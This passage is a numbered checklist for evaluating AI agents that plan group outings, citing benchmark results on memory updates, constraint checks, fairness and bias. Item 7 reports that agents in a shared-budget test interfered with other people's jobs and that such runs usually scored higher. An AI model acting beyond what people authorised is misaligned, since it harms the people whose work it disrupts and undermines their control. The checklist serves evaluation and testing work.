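2. Change a wish halfway through and see whether the plan changes too. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Org-Agent*, tested how well systems running on the old model GPT-4o-mini could answer questions about group conversations. On questions about updated information, the search system HippoRAG2 was right only 19% of the time, and the memory system LightMem was never right.
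3. Use code to check refusals, allergies and spending caps, as well as journeys and opening hours. At most 12% of any model's plans passed GroupTravelBench's checks, which don't even cover refusals.
4. Look at the lowest individual score as well as the average and the evenness. A perfect fairness ratio can mean that everyone is equally miserable.
5. For small groups, compare the plan with the best one that a solver can find. With the shared computing budget, even the agent running on Claude Opus 5 missed about a third of the possible value.
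6. Swap the members' names, titles and speaking order, and check that the same tastes lead to the same plan. Job titles affected Claude-Sonnet-4.5, and speaking order affected which proposals Kikuta's simulated travellers accepted.
7. Compare the agent's bookings and cancellations with what people authorised. In the shared-budget test, runs in which agents interfered with other people's jobs usually scored higher.
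8. Ask each person in private how the outing was, and keep the answers for each person over several months. One of Kikuta's simulated travellers accepted an itinerary that she later scored 3 out of 10, and a single Saturday can't show whether Dev always gets the worst of it.
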